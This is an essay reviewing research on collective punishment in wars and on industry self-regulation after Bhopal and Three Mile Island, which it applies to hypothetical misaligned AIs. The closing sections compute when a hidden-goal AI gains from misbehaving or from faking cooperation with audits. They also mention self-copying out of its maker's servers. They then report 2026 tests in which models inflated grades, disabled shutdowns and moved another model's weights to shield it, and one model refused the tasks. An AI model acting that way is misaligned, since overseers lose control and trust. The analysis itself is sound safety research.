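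## Field studies of reprisals in war and occupation

Armies fighting rebels have often struck whole villages for what a few residents did. These penalties were far heavier than a fine in a laboratory game, and villagers could respond in ways the players couldn't, such as fleeing, informing or joining the rebels. Researchers have compared places that armies struck with similar places they spared.

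### When obedience protects nobody

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas set out the main theory in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He called violence selective when an army targets individuals it suspects, and indiscriminate when it targets people for something they share with others, such as where they live. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) restates the argument that villagers can reduce their risk of selective violence by staying out of the rebellion. If the army bombs the whole village, however, those who stayed out are in about as much danger as those who joined.

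Some invented figures show how this could help the rebels. Suppose an army that picks out individuals kills 10 percent of the rebels in a year and 1 percent of the other villagers. Joining the rebels then adds 9 percentage points to a villager's risk of being killed. If the army bombs villages instead, it might kill 6 percent of the people living there but only 4 percent of the rebels, who have tunnels and lookouts. In that case, joining reduces a villager's risk by 2 points. Villagers who care only about staying alive should join, even if they aren't angry at the army.

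Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, describes how rebels can exploit reprisals by attacking from areas they don't fully control, so that the army retaliates against people who had not yet sided with the rebels. Kalyvas thought that indiscriminate violence usually, but not always, backfires, and he acknowledged that this conclusion did not rest on systematic research.

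### Bombing in Vietnam

The theory is hard to test because armies strike where rebels are already strong. In South Vietnam, American aircraft bombed hamlets fully controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist rebels, about ten times as often as hamlets fully controlled by the government. The Viet Cong would therefore be strong in bombed places even if the bombs had no effect.

Kocher and colleagues dealt with this by comparing hamlets that started at the same level of control. They studied more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969, using American advisers' reports to rate each one from full government control to full Viet Cong control. They counted a hamlet as bombed if a raid fell within 2 kilometers of its center in September. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong moderately controlled in July, about 50 percent of the unbombed ones had moved toward government control by December, compared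 with 39 percent of the bombed ones. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 51 percent of the unbombed ones were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 74 percent of the bombed ones. The pattern held when they allowed for the strength of the Viet Cong in the surrounding district.

They also used each hamlet's earlier ratings to predict whether it would be bombed, to separate the effect of the bombing from the reasons for it. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, doubt that this works, because a hamlet's earlier control probably affects its later control in other ways too. They relied instead on chance differences in a security score that military planners used, in part, to choose targets. A computer calculated the score from the answers to 169 questions, rounding to whole numbers along the way, so two hamlets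 with almost identical answers could get different scores. Aircraft were more likely to bomb the one that had just missed the higher score.

Dell and Querubin compared such hamlets and estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. This is a large effect, since 38 percent of villages had a squad on average. The squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase probably reflects new recruits and not troops arriving from elsewhere. The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. During a trial in 1969, the computer calculated scores but planners didn't receive them, and hamlets that had just missed a higher score did no worse than the others. This supports the conclusion that the bombing caused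 the differences.

The bombing also led to more bombing, because a village that became less secure got a lower score in the next quarter. The estimates apply only to places bombed because of a low score, so they don't cover strikes where planners had good intelligence about an important target.

American forces dropped leaflets telling villagers to ask the Viet Cong to leave and warning that they could "expect death from the sky" if they let the rebels use their village. This was a demand for in-group policing, but unarmed farmers had no way to drive out armed guerrillas. The warnings were also so general and frequent that people could hardly tell whether their own village was a target.

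Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower in one region, while in the other the Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local security forces and provided schools and medical care. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents had more favorable views of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Since the Marines combined restraint with aid and protection, the comparison can't isolate the effect of restraint.

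### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall found that indiscriminate violence had the opposite effect in Chechnya, where Russian forces were fighting separatist and Islamist rebels. From 2000 to 2005, artillery at two Russian bases shelled 73 towns and villages within range but not 74 others. At the base responsible for 71 percent of the shelling, military doctrine called for fire at random times to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. At the other, drunken or careless soldiers did much of the shelling. The shells therefore seem to have hit villages largely by chance.

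Lyall paired the site of each of 159 strikes with an unshelled place that was similar in such respects as population, poverty, altitude and the number of recent rebel attacks and Russian sweeps. He counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled places and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelled places' extra drop of 0.51 attacks is about 24 percent of their average before the strikes. The strikes killed at least 265 people, and Lyall stresses that he is not endorsing such tactics, which are war crimes.

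The rebels don't seem to have moved their attacks elsewhere, since attacks did not rise in neighboring villages. The chance of a first attack was highest in the two weeks after a strike and then declined, so revenge did not build up slowly.

Lyall suggests that villagers may blame the rebels for bringing on the shelling and press them to stop attacking. He mentions people who petitioned rebels in Vietnam and Sudan, villages that changed sides in Algeria, and villagers in Guatemala who formed patrols to keep rebels out and show the army their loyalty. But he had no data on whether Chechen villagers did any of this, so he could show that attacks fell but not why.

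A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the shelling was truly random. Lyall found that none of the characteristics he recorded did much better than a coin toss at predicting which villages would be shelled, but Russian officers could still have acted on information he didn't have.

### Demolished houses

If Kalyvas is right, people should respond differently to a penalty for something they did than to a penalty for where they live. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compares the two within one conflict, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005. The Israeli army demolished 628 houses as punishment because a suicide attacker, or someone suspected or convicted of involvement in violence, had lived there. In 2004 and 2005 it also demolished 1,172 houses because of their location, for example along Gaza's border with Egypt, regardless of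 who lived in them.

The researchers tracked how many suicide attackers came from each of 16 districts, month by month. An increase of one standard deviation in punitive demolitions, or about two more houses in a month, led to 11.7 percent fewer attackers from the average district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation in demolitions based on location led to 48.7 percent more. (Without adjustments for differences between districts and years, punitive demolitions also appeared to go with more attacks, because the most violent districts had more of both.)

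Benmelech and colleagues classify punitive demolitions as selective, but the attacker was often already dead, and the people who lost their homes were mostly his relatives. The demolitions punished a household collectively, with little direct effect on the neighbors. They could deter an attacker who cared what happened to his family.

The deterrent effect was also small. It was clearest in the first month, had nearly vanished within six, and didn't extend to neighboring districts. The study covers only suicide attacks, so it can't rule out that demolitions provoked other kinds of violence. All but 25 of the location-based demolitions were in Gaza, and the data cover only two years, so their estimated effect is less certain than that of punitive demolitions.

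### Families who turned in relatives

Israeli officials defended the punitive demolition policy by describing cases in which relatives of people recruited for suicide attacks had contacted the army and helped it try to stop the attack, to save their houses. Udi Shani, a general who led a commission on the policy, told The New Republic that most of the military and security professionals wanted to continue it because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. The commission opposed it anyway, partly for moral reasons and partly for public relations.

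This was in-group policing within a household. Relatives might notice a recruit's plans before the army did, they had only one person to stop, and they could telephone the army to stop the recruit for them. They stood to lose their home if the attack went ahead. But the policy also covered the houses of people in detention, so a family that reported a son had to trust the army to spare its house. The unarmed Vietnamese farmers faced an unmanageable task and had no assurance that they would be safe if they tried it.

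Relatives who turned in a would-be suicide attacker may have wanted to save his life as well as avoid a demolition. There is no count of such reports, and most of the people who described them were defending the policy. Attacks fell after punitive demolitions, which could be because families informed on recruits, but also because recruits changed their minds.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How the army chose its targets | What the researchers measured | Result |
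|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | Mostly areas where rebels were strong | Who controlled the hamlet | Control shifted toward the rebels |
| Dell and Querubin | Partly by a rounded security score | Local guerrillas, attacks and government services | More rebel activity, weaker government |
| Lyall | Largely by chance | Rebel attacks | About 24 percent fewer |
| Benmelech and colleagues, punitive demolitions | Homes of attackers and suspects | Suicide attackers | 11.7 percent fewer |
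| Benmelech and colleagues, other demolitions | Houses in certain locations | Suicide attackers | 48.7 percent more |

Kalyvas's theory fits every row except Lyall's. Kocher and colleagues suggest that villagers may have had more influence over the Chechen rebels, who fought in bands of 10 to 25, mostly organized by village, than over the Viet Cong, who had a party hierarchy and outside support. A collective penalty may thus work if the group can control its offenders but backfire otherwise.

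The studies also measured different things. Rebels have little need to attack a village they completely control, so a fall in attacks could mean that they are winning. Shelling might therefore have reduced attacks in Chechnya while strengthening the rebels' hold, and Lyall's data on attacks can't show whether it did. Dell and Querubin measured attacks and rebel control in Vietnam, and found that bombing made both Viet Cong attacks and the presence of a local guerrilla squad more likely.

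Counting rebel bands can also be misleading. During the Second World War, German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo after partisans destroyed one of their convoys. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. According to Lyall, the partisans had split their bands in half because German violence had made it dangerous to gather in large groups, so the increase was not evidence of a backlash.

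The effect of reprisals also depends on whether people can move to safety. Some American strategists hoped that bombing would drive farmers into cities and government camps, where the rebels couldn't reach them. Dell and Querubin found little migration. One man who had moved to Saigon said that those who stayed behind were mostly poor farmers who couldn't make a living in government-held areas. But according to an account Lyall cites, heavy shelling in one province emptied the countryside and broke up the Viet Cong's support. An army may weaken rebels by striking villages if the residents can move to its side, though the residents suffer terribly. Those who can't move may find that the rebels are their best protection.

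The strength of the army could also explain some of the difference. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes Zhukov's study of Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, which suggests that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough. It has then been too violent to regain its authority, and the rebels can still escalate. Strength in this sense takes more than firepower. American forces dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam and still could not tell most rebels from their neighbors. Punitive demolitions required the Israeli army to control the ground and know who had done what.

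Lyall followed events for 90 days, and the longer-term effects could be different. *Random or Retributive?*, by David Siroky and a colleague, accepts that indiscriminate violence has reduced rebel activity in targeted places in the short run, but argues that this doesn't make it effective. However, Kocher and colleagues found that bombing had helped the rebels after only three months, so the length of the study can't fully explain the different findings.

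### What carries over to AIs

Kalyvas argues that a threat deters only if obeying makes a party safer than offending. This part of his argument doesn't depend on human feelings, so it would apply to an AI with a lasting goal as much as to a villager. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tutor would gain 25 from some misconduct, but that people would catch it 40 percent of the time and retrain it, for a loss of 100. If people never punish the tutor for what other AIs do, the misconduct has an expected loss of 40, which is more than the gain, so the tutor does better to behave.

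Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that people catch the freight AI, and that if they do, they always retrain the tutor too (a spread of 1). The tutor will then lose everything half the time even if it behaves. If the two discoveries are independent, misconduct raises its chance of losing everything from 50 to 70 percent. That adds only 20 to its expected loss, so the tutor does better to misbehave. Misbehaving becomes the better choice once the spread exceeds 0.75. A response that distinguishes between AIs keeps the spread low for those that behave well, which preserves their reason to do so.

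People who want safe AI may find it hard to respond this way. An engineer who discovers the tutor's hidden goal will want to remove it whether or not the tutor has ever acted on it. Like the demolitions along the Gaza border, removing the goal would be a precaution based on what the target is rather than what it did. Good conduct would therefore protect the tutor only until someone found the goal. But retraining may remove the danger, while the people who lost their houses in Gaza remained, often with a new grievance. Any backlash would have to come from AIs that expect to be retrained and still have time to act.

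Much of the backlash in these wars came from motives that AIs may not have. One North Vietnamese soldier, for example, volunteered to fight in the south after an American bomb killed his fiancée. A suicide attacker might give up his plan to save his parents' house, but the freight AI has no such tie to the tutor.

Bombing turned neutral villagers into guerrillas, but a crackdown gives an AI without a hidden goal no obvious reason to turn against people. The 27-percentage-point figure from Vietnam is therefore weak evidence of how many AIs would resist. The rebels could also offer recruits weapons, hiding places and comrades, whereas as far as anyone knows, no organization of misaligned AIs exists that could shelter the tutor.

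A villager can sometimes escape the bombing by walking to a town, without breaking any rule. An AI can leave its maker's servers only by copying itself out, which is the kind of misconduct people fear most. The closest it can come to moving to the government's side is distancing itself from AIs that misbehave, for instance by accepting closer monitoring.

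## The chemical industry after Bhopal

Villagers in these wars often had relatives or friends among the rebels, but companies in the same industry seldom have such ties. Each company pursues its own profit and competes with the others for customers, so in that respect companies are a closer match for AIs with different goals. In December 1984, an accident at one company's plant in Bhopal made people afraid of the whole chemical industry, and the other companies had to decide how to respond.

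### Losses at companies that had no part in the accident

Union Carbide, an American company, had a plant in the Indian city of Bhopal that held methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides. One night in early December 1984, the chemical escaped. It killed an estimated 2,000 to 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. Union Carbide claimed that the cause was sabotage, while others blamed a poorly trained employee and bad maintenance.

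Share prices give a rough measure of how far the harm spread to other companies, because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, compared the share prices of American chemical companies with what the overall market's movement would predict. Over the first five trading days, Union Carbide's shares fell about 26 percent relative to that prediction. Shares of companies that used chemicals similar to the one that leaked fell 1.9 percent, and those of other chemical companies fell 1.2 percent, or about 0.07 and 0.05 times Union Carbide's loss. Both groups had recovered by the 20th trading day after the news, when Union Carbide was still down about 26 percent.

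These losses are small and only weakly statistically significant. Still, *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) also found a significant fall in the shares of other chemical companies. Companies that had disclosed more environmental information in their financial reports before the leak lost less. Investors may have taken fuller disclosure as a sign that a company was ready for the stricter rules that were likely to follow. They may also have learned less from Bhopal about a company that had already described its hazards.

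Something similar happened in 1986, when Congress amended the Superfund law, which makes chemical producers help pay for cleaning up toxic waste. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* reports some evidence that chemical companies with fuller disclosures lost less market value when the amendments passed, while those with more exposure to cleanup costs lost more. But companies chose how much to disclose, so those that disclosed more may have lost less because they were better run.

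### When a scandal helps rivals

An accident can also raise the share prices of other companies. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Patten and Nance found in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment* that the shares of 25 other petroleum companies did significantly better than expected over the next 15 trading days. An executive at Amoco, a rival, complained that people had lumped his company in with Exxon, but investors evidently expected the industry's gains to outweigh the harm. They did take the harm into account, since companies that discussed Alaskan operations in their reports gained less. Larger companies and those that had disclosed less about the environment also gained less.

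The BP oil spill had the opposite effect. According to *The BP Oil Spill*, oil and gas companies operating in US waters lost value. Rivals have also lost value in other industries. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a 1985 study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

So an accident at one company doesn't always hurt the others in its industry. A rival seems most likely to lose if the accident also reveals something about how the rival operates, or makes stricter rules likely. It gains if customers switch to it, or if a shortage raises the price of what it sells. This suggests that a scandal about a flawed training method would hurt the tutor, but one about how the freight company stored its records might not. An AI that competes with the freight scheduler for customers could gain from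 either scandal if its maker could show that it had used different methods.

### A shared reputation

King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that the companies in an industry share a reputation commons, because outsiders can't tell them apart. The commons is like a fishery, where a fisherman who takes too many fish keeps the whole catch but shares the damage to the stock with all the others. Similarly, a chemical company that neglects safety keeps all the money it saves, but part of the damage to public trust falls on its rivals.

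An industry's reputation is a commons only if people can't judge each company by its own conduct. Most people couldn't do this for chemical companies in the 1980s. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that in the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between an individual company and the chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, favorable public opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. Bhopal was the most prominent of several accidents in that period, so it probably doesn't account for the whole change.

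Insurers and governments also treated companies as a group, partly because they couldn't separate the good from the bad. An insurance broker said in 1985 that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" even to chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public. Since the US government couldn't establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up the dumps. Miceli and Segerson's model would predict this. A common rule may also be easier for governments to administer and harder for any one company to bend through corruption.

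Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, insisted that Bhopal was "an industry issue" and not just his company's. Union Carbide had an obvious interest in this view, because it moved some of the blame to others, but executives at innocent companies came to agree with him. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled that Bhopal had taught companies that even the best safety record wouldn't protect them from another company's accident.

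### Pooling or standing apart

A company in this position can try to persuade people that it is safer than its rivals. Joining a group with strict standards can help, but only if the standards are harder for careless companies to meet than for careful ones and somebody independent checks that members meet them. People also need a way to reward or punish individual companies, such as by choosing whom to buy from.

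Some invented figures show why the standards and the checks matter. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any company. If meeting the standards costs a careful company 4 and a careless one 15, only careful companies will join, and customers can trust the members. If nobody checks and signing up costs 1, careless companies will join too, and customers won't be able to judge a company's safety from its membership.

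Alternatively, the companies can work together to protect the whole industry. They might police one another to reduce accidents, or lobby and advertise together to make people less alarmed by the accidents that still happen. Each company will be tempted to leave the expense to others. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that associations have imposed such codes only in industries that citizens and governments regard as inherently unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

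### Responsible Care

The chemical industry chose to respond as a group, through a program called Responsible Care. The Canadian chemical producers' association launched it in 1985, according to *Measuring and Controlling Sustainability*. The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in October 1989, nearly five years after Bhopal. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the program, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

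In the United States, every member of the association had to take part. The program consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as plant safety, pollution, transport and relations with neighbors. King and Lenox point out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

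Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the program, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. It offered to help slow members instead, which one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. Antitrust law is also an obstacle for AI developers who want to pause together.

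The program's supporters expected informal pressure to make up for the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record might be embarrassed when its chief executive had to sit in a closed meeting with others who knew about it. Chemical companies also buy a lot from one another, so a large company could put pressure on a small supplier. Fearon and Laitin's traders had similar leverage over a neighbor who cheated. Barnett and King note that, apart from a few anecdotes, nobody has observed chemical companies using such leverage.

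Companies joined even though those that stayed out could get many of the benefits. King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other companies, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* found evidence in ten years of data that companies took part to sustain an institution that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain benefits reserved for members.

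Members also tended to pollute more than other companies of their size and type. They may have joined because they had more to learn about reducing pollution. But heavy polluters also need the respectability of membership more.

### Whether members polluted less

To test the program, King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that US factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the actual emissions with the prediction to measure how clean it was relative to similar facilities.

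From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The gap was small, about 6 percent of the typical difference between companies each year, and it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that members did worse is therefore weak, and there was no sign that they did better.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After the program began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by turning the attention of activists and regulators toward them. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater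 efficiency.

The effect of membership is hard to measure because companies chose whether to join. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hard to reduce, the program could look useless even if it helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on conditions at a company's other plants. For instance, if political pressure at a New Jersey plant leads Dow to join, Dow's Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution.

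An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was reducing it by about 6 percent a year, so the increase offset more than a year of average reductions.

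In the unadjusted figures, by contrast, this kind of pollution fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000 and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants. The unfavorable finding therefore depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between the two groups, such as size and earlier pollution. The number of employees is also only a rough measure of a plant's output. Research on voluntary pollution programs in general is just as divided, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found them quite effective, ineffective or counterproductive. Even so, neither of the two main studies of Responsible Care, which used different methods, found that the program made members cleaner.

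### Whether accidents did less harm to other companies

Barnett and King asked whether the same program reduced the harm that one company's accident did to others. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 in which somebody was hurt or killed. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from expectations over the next five days. Their sample had 735 companies.

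Over the whole period, an accident that injured three or four employees cost the responsible company about 1.4 percent of its share value and other companies in the same line of business about 0.15 percent, a spread of roughly 0.1. If an employee died, the responsible company lost another 2.6 percent and the others another 0.83 percent, which raised the spread to about 0.25. As with the chatbot incidents, more serious harm was associated with a broader response.

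An average accident cost other companies about 0.3 percent before Bhopal, about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost nothing afterward. If the responsible companies lost 1.4 percent throughout, the spread rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 and then fell to nearly zero. On this evidence, Bhopal harmed other companies more by making people sensitive to later accidents than it did directly, since Kalra and colleagues found that the direct losses soon disappeared.

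The early part of this pattern rests on few accidents. Only about 4 percent of Barnett and King's observations come from before Bhopal, which would be about four accidents, and about another 17 percent come from the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care. They checked whether people had become less worried as Bhopal receded, and found no significant effect of time. But many other things changed around 1990, and there is no comparison industry to show what would have happened without Responsible Care.

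More persuasive evidence comes from comparing members with non-members. Barnett and King found that once the program existed, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry than accidents at association members had done before. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. The program therefore didn't distinguish members from other companies, which is not surprising, since nobody independent was checking them. Each member benefited all its competitors, including non-members.

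### Reassurance without cleaner plants

Barnett and King think communication, rather than any fall in pollution, made accidents less damaging. The program's first code required companies to tell local people about the risks of their plants. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved an emergency center that put responders in touch with experts on the chemicals involved. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, although he still expected accidents. Somebody who already knows that a plant handles dangerous chemicals, and has met the people who run it, will learn less from a small leak.

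Joint policing may thus have protected the industry's reputation without much changing its members' conduct. King and Lenox warn that such a program can act as a smoke screen, because companies all display the same emblem instead of responding to public pressure in different ways that outsiders could learn from. The political scientist Michael Givel, whom Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, studied formerly confidential documents from the trade association and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

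This argument has gaps. Members might have reduced the risk of explosions without reducing pollution from normal operations. Barnett and King measured the harm done by each accident, not how often accidents happened, and they didn't directly observe how companies communicated. People may also have been too frightened after Bhopal, and plant tours may have given them a more accurate picture of the danger, in which case the reassurance wasn't deceptive.

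The industry later accepted outside checks. Barnett and King report that articles questioning the program's results helped bring about a change in its leadership, and that the association reportedly began to discipline some members. According to the Duke Chronicle, the industry answered Lenox's criticism in 2002 by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the industry made independent certification mandatory for all members in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims some credit for the program's reform. The pollution studies cover no years after 2001, so their findings apply only to the earlier form of the program.

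### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry had its own crisis in 1979, when an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the public deeply afraid of nuclear power. A portfolio of electric utility shares lost value, and by 2008 American regulators still had not approved a new nuclear plant. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to assess one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that each licensed plant operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, from the same idea.

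Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. This is one scholar's assessment, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare for counting them to confirm it. But King and Lenox draw on his work to explain INPO's greater force, and their reasons are plausible.

| | Responsible Care in its first decade | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 companies, many of them competitors | Fewer companies, with less competition because of government regulation |
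| Who assessed members | Each member assessed itself | INPO |
| What happened to poor performers | The association offered help and expelled nobody | INPO could report them to the government regulator |
| Strongest penalty in practice | Embarrassment | A plant shutdown |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the regulator behind INPO. INPO has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, after which the commission could inspect the plant, and in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore didn't need the power to punish, as long as it knew what was happening inside the plants and had a regulator that would act on what it said.

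King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know how each company is performing but have no stake in the result. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, similarly argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody can coerce the few that don't. Levinson's theory of collective punishment relies on insiders because they know the most. INPO's example suggests that insiders police best when they can report what they know to an outsider who has more power and less reason to be lenient.

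### How companies differ from AIs

This research applies most directly to AI developers, who share a reputation and have begun to make joint statements and accept common controls. If those controls work the way Responsible Care did in its first decade, people may become less alarmed by each incident while AIs' hidden goals remain. A misaligned AI would then benefit from its maker's public relations without doing anything itself. Controls like INPO's would be a threat to it if inspectors could detect a hidden goal.

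The chemical companies made the public less alarmed by accidents, an option that the tutor's earlier calculation left out. They don't seem to have covered up one another's accidents, and there is little sign that they restrained one another's pollution. The tutor's expected loss from silence was 30 when the spread was 0.6. If AIs in general could accustom people to small, openly reported faults, so that the spread fell to 0.3, that loss would fall to 15 without any change in the tutor's or the freight AI's goals.

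AIs would have a weaker reason than companies to provide this benefit. In Barnett and King's results, other companies were safer because the company that had the accident belonged to the program. A company can expect to survive most of its own accidents. Union Carbide kept about three-quarters of its share value in the weeks after Bhopal and could still suffer from its rivals' later accidents, so it still had a reason to support an arrangement that protected everybody. The freight AI loses its goal once people catch it, so it then gains nothing from protecting the tutor. It would make itself look open in advance only if that also reduced the danger to itself.

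The dirtier companies' readiness to join Responsible Care suggests that an AI's willingness to cooperate shouldn't be treated as evidence that it is safe. A misaligned AI needs a good reputation more than a sound one does, and it can promise to behave without giving anything up. Agreeing to an audit is better evidence if the audit is good at finding hidden goals. Suppose that the misaligned tutor would lose 100 if its hidden goal were found, and that an audit would find it 60 percent of the time. Accepting the audit would give it an expected loss of 60, while a sound tutor would lose almost nothing. Only the sound tutor would volunteer, so its offer would be informative. If the audit found hidden goals only 5 percent of the time, the misaligned tutor's expected loss would be just 5, and it might well volunteer too, to look safe.

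Companies could also organize in ways that AIs can't. American chemical producers had a trade association, founded in 1872, with staff, meetings and lawyers, and they still took almost five years after Bhopal to adopt their codes. AIs that conceal their goals can't meet openly to agree on a code, and many will not be in service for five years.

On the other hand, the other chemical companies' losses after Bhopal were small, while the tutor could lose everything. The nuclear utilities had more at stake than the chemical companies and built a stronger policing system, so we may underestimate what AIs would be willing to do if we judge by the chemical industry's weak policing. But INPO could assess its members' plants because the members let it in, and the tutor has no such access to the freight AI.

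## Tests of how AI models treat other AI models

The behavior of villagers, laboratory volunteers and chemical companies can only suggest how an AI would act when another AI gets into trouble. In 2026 several teams of researchers tested AI models in that situation. These tests can show whether models that learned from human writing protect one another unprompted, join secret alliances or expose each other's failures. Today's models probably have no lasting goals, so the tests can't show how far the misaligned tutor would go to protect its quiz scores.

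### Protecting another model from shutdown

Around the end of March 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of "peer preservation", their term for one model acting to prevent another's shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that they tested seven leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

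*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes tests in which each model worked for a fictional company and had to grade a second AI's answers, report on its finances or clear out a server that held the second AI's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the second AI being shut down or deleted, and nobody asked the model to protect it. In one grading task, company policy was to shut down any AI that scored below 80 percent, and the second AI's answers were bad enough to fail.

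The model also had a record of 47 rounds it had supposedly played with the second AI, in games where players can trust or cheat each other. In the record, the second AI had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if it had played fairly, 5.2 if its behavior had been mixed and 2.1 if it had cheated. The researchers chose games because games have nothing to do with grading or servers, which gave the model less reason to think that the second AI would be useful to it.

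All seven models protected the second AI at significant rates. They raised failing scores, disabled the shutdown setting or moved the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a partner's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly, refusing tasks that would lead to the shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal.

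For grading, the researchers counted only inflation beyond that in a version that mentioned no shutdown, so generosity alone didn't count as protection. For the server tasks, they counted every run in which the weights ended up somewhere else, which would include runs where the model was careless. But carelessness wouldn't explain why protection varied with the trust score. All seven models protected even partners that had cheated them, though they protected trusted ones considerably more.

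*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by outside researchers, repeated the tests on five of the models and found the same trend in most of them. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The Berkeley team also got different figures when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model. The behavior therefore seems real, but a figure like 99.7 percent may change from one month to the next.

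### Loyalty, imitation or confusion

Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that made the models' idea of harm too broad, and a genuine wish to preserve other AIs. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), her co-author Yujin Potter said the term "peer preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

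Critics favor the more mundane explanations. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect this result because models learn from human data and humans tend to be protective. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought the study made the models seem too human and that "models are just doing weird things". Others suspected that the models had detected that the scenario was simulated.

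The outside replication has the best evidence on loyalty. In one version, a low score would get a human employee fired instead of getting an AI shut down, with everything else unchanged. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. So the results don't require any special solidarity among AIs, since the models may protect anyone they have worked with. The results fit Dickerson's explanation, but they also fit the models having an overly broad idea of harm.

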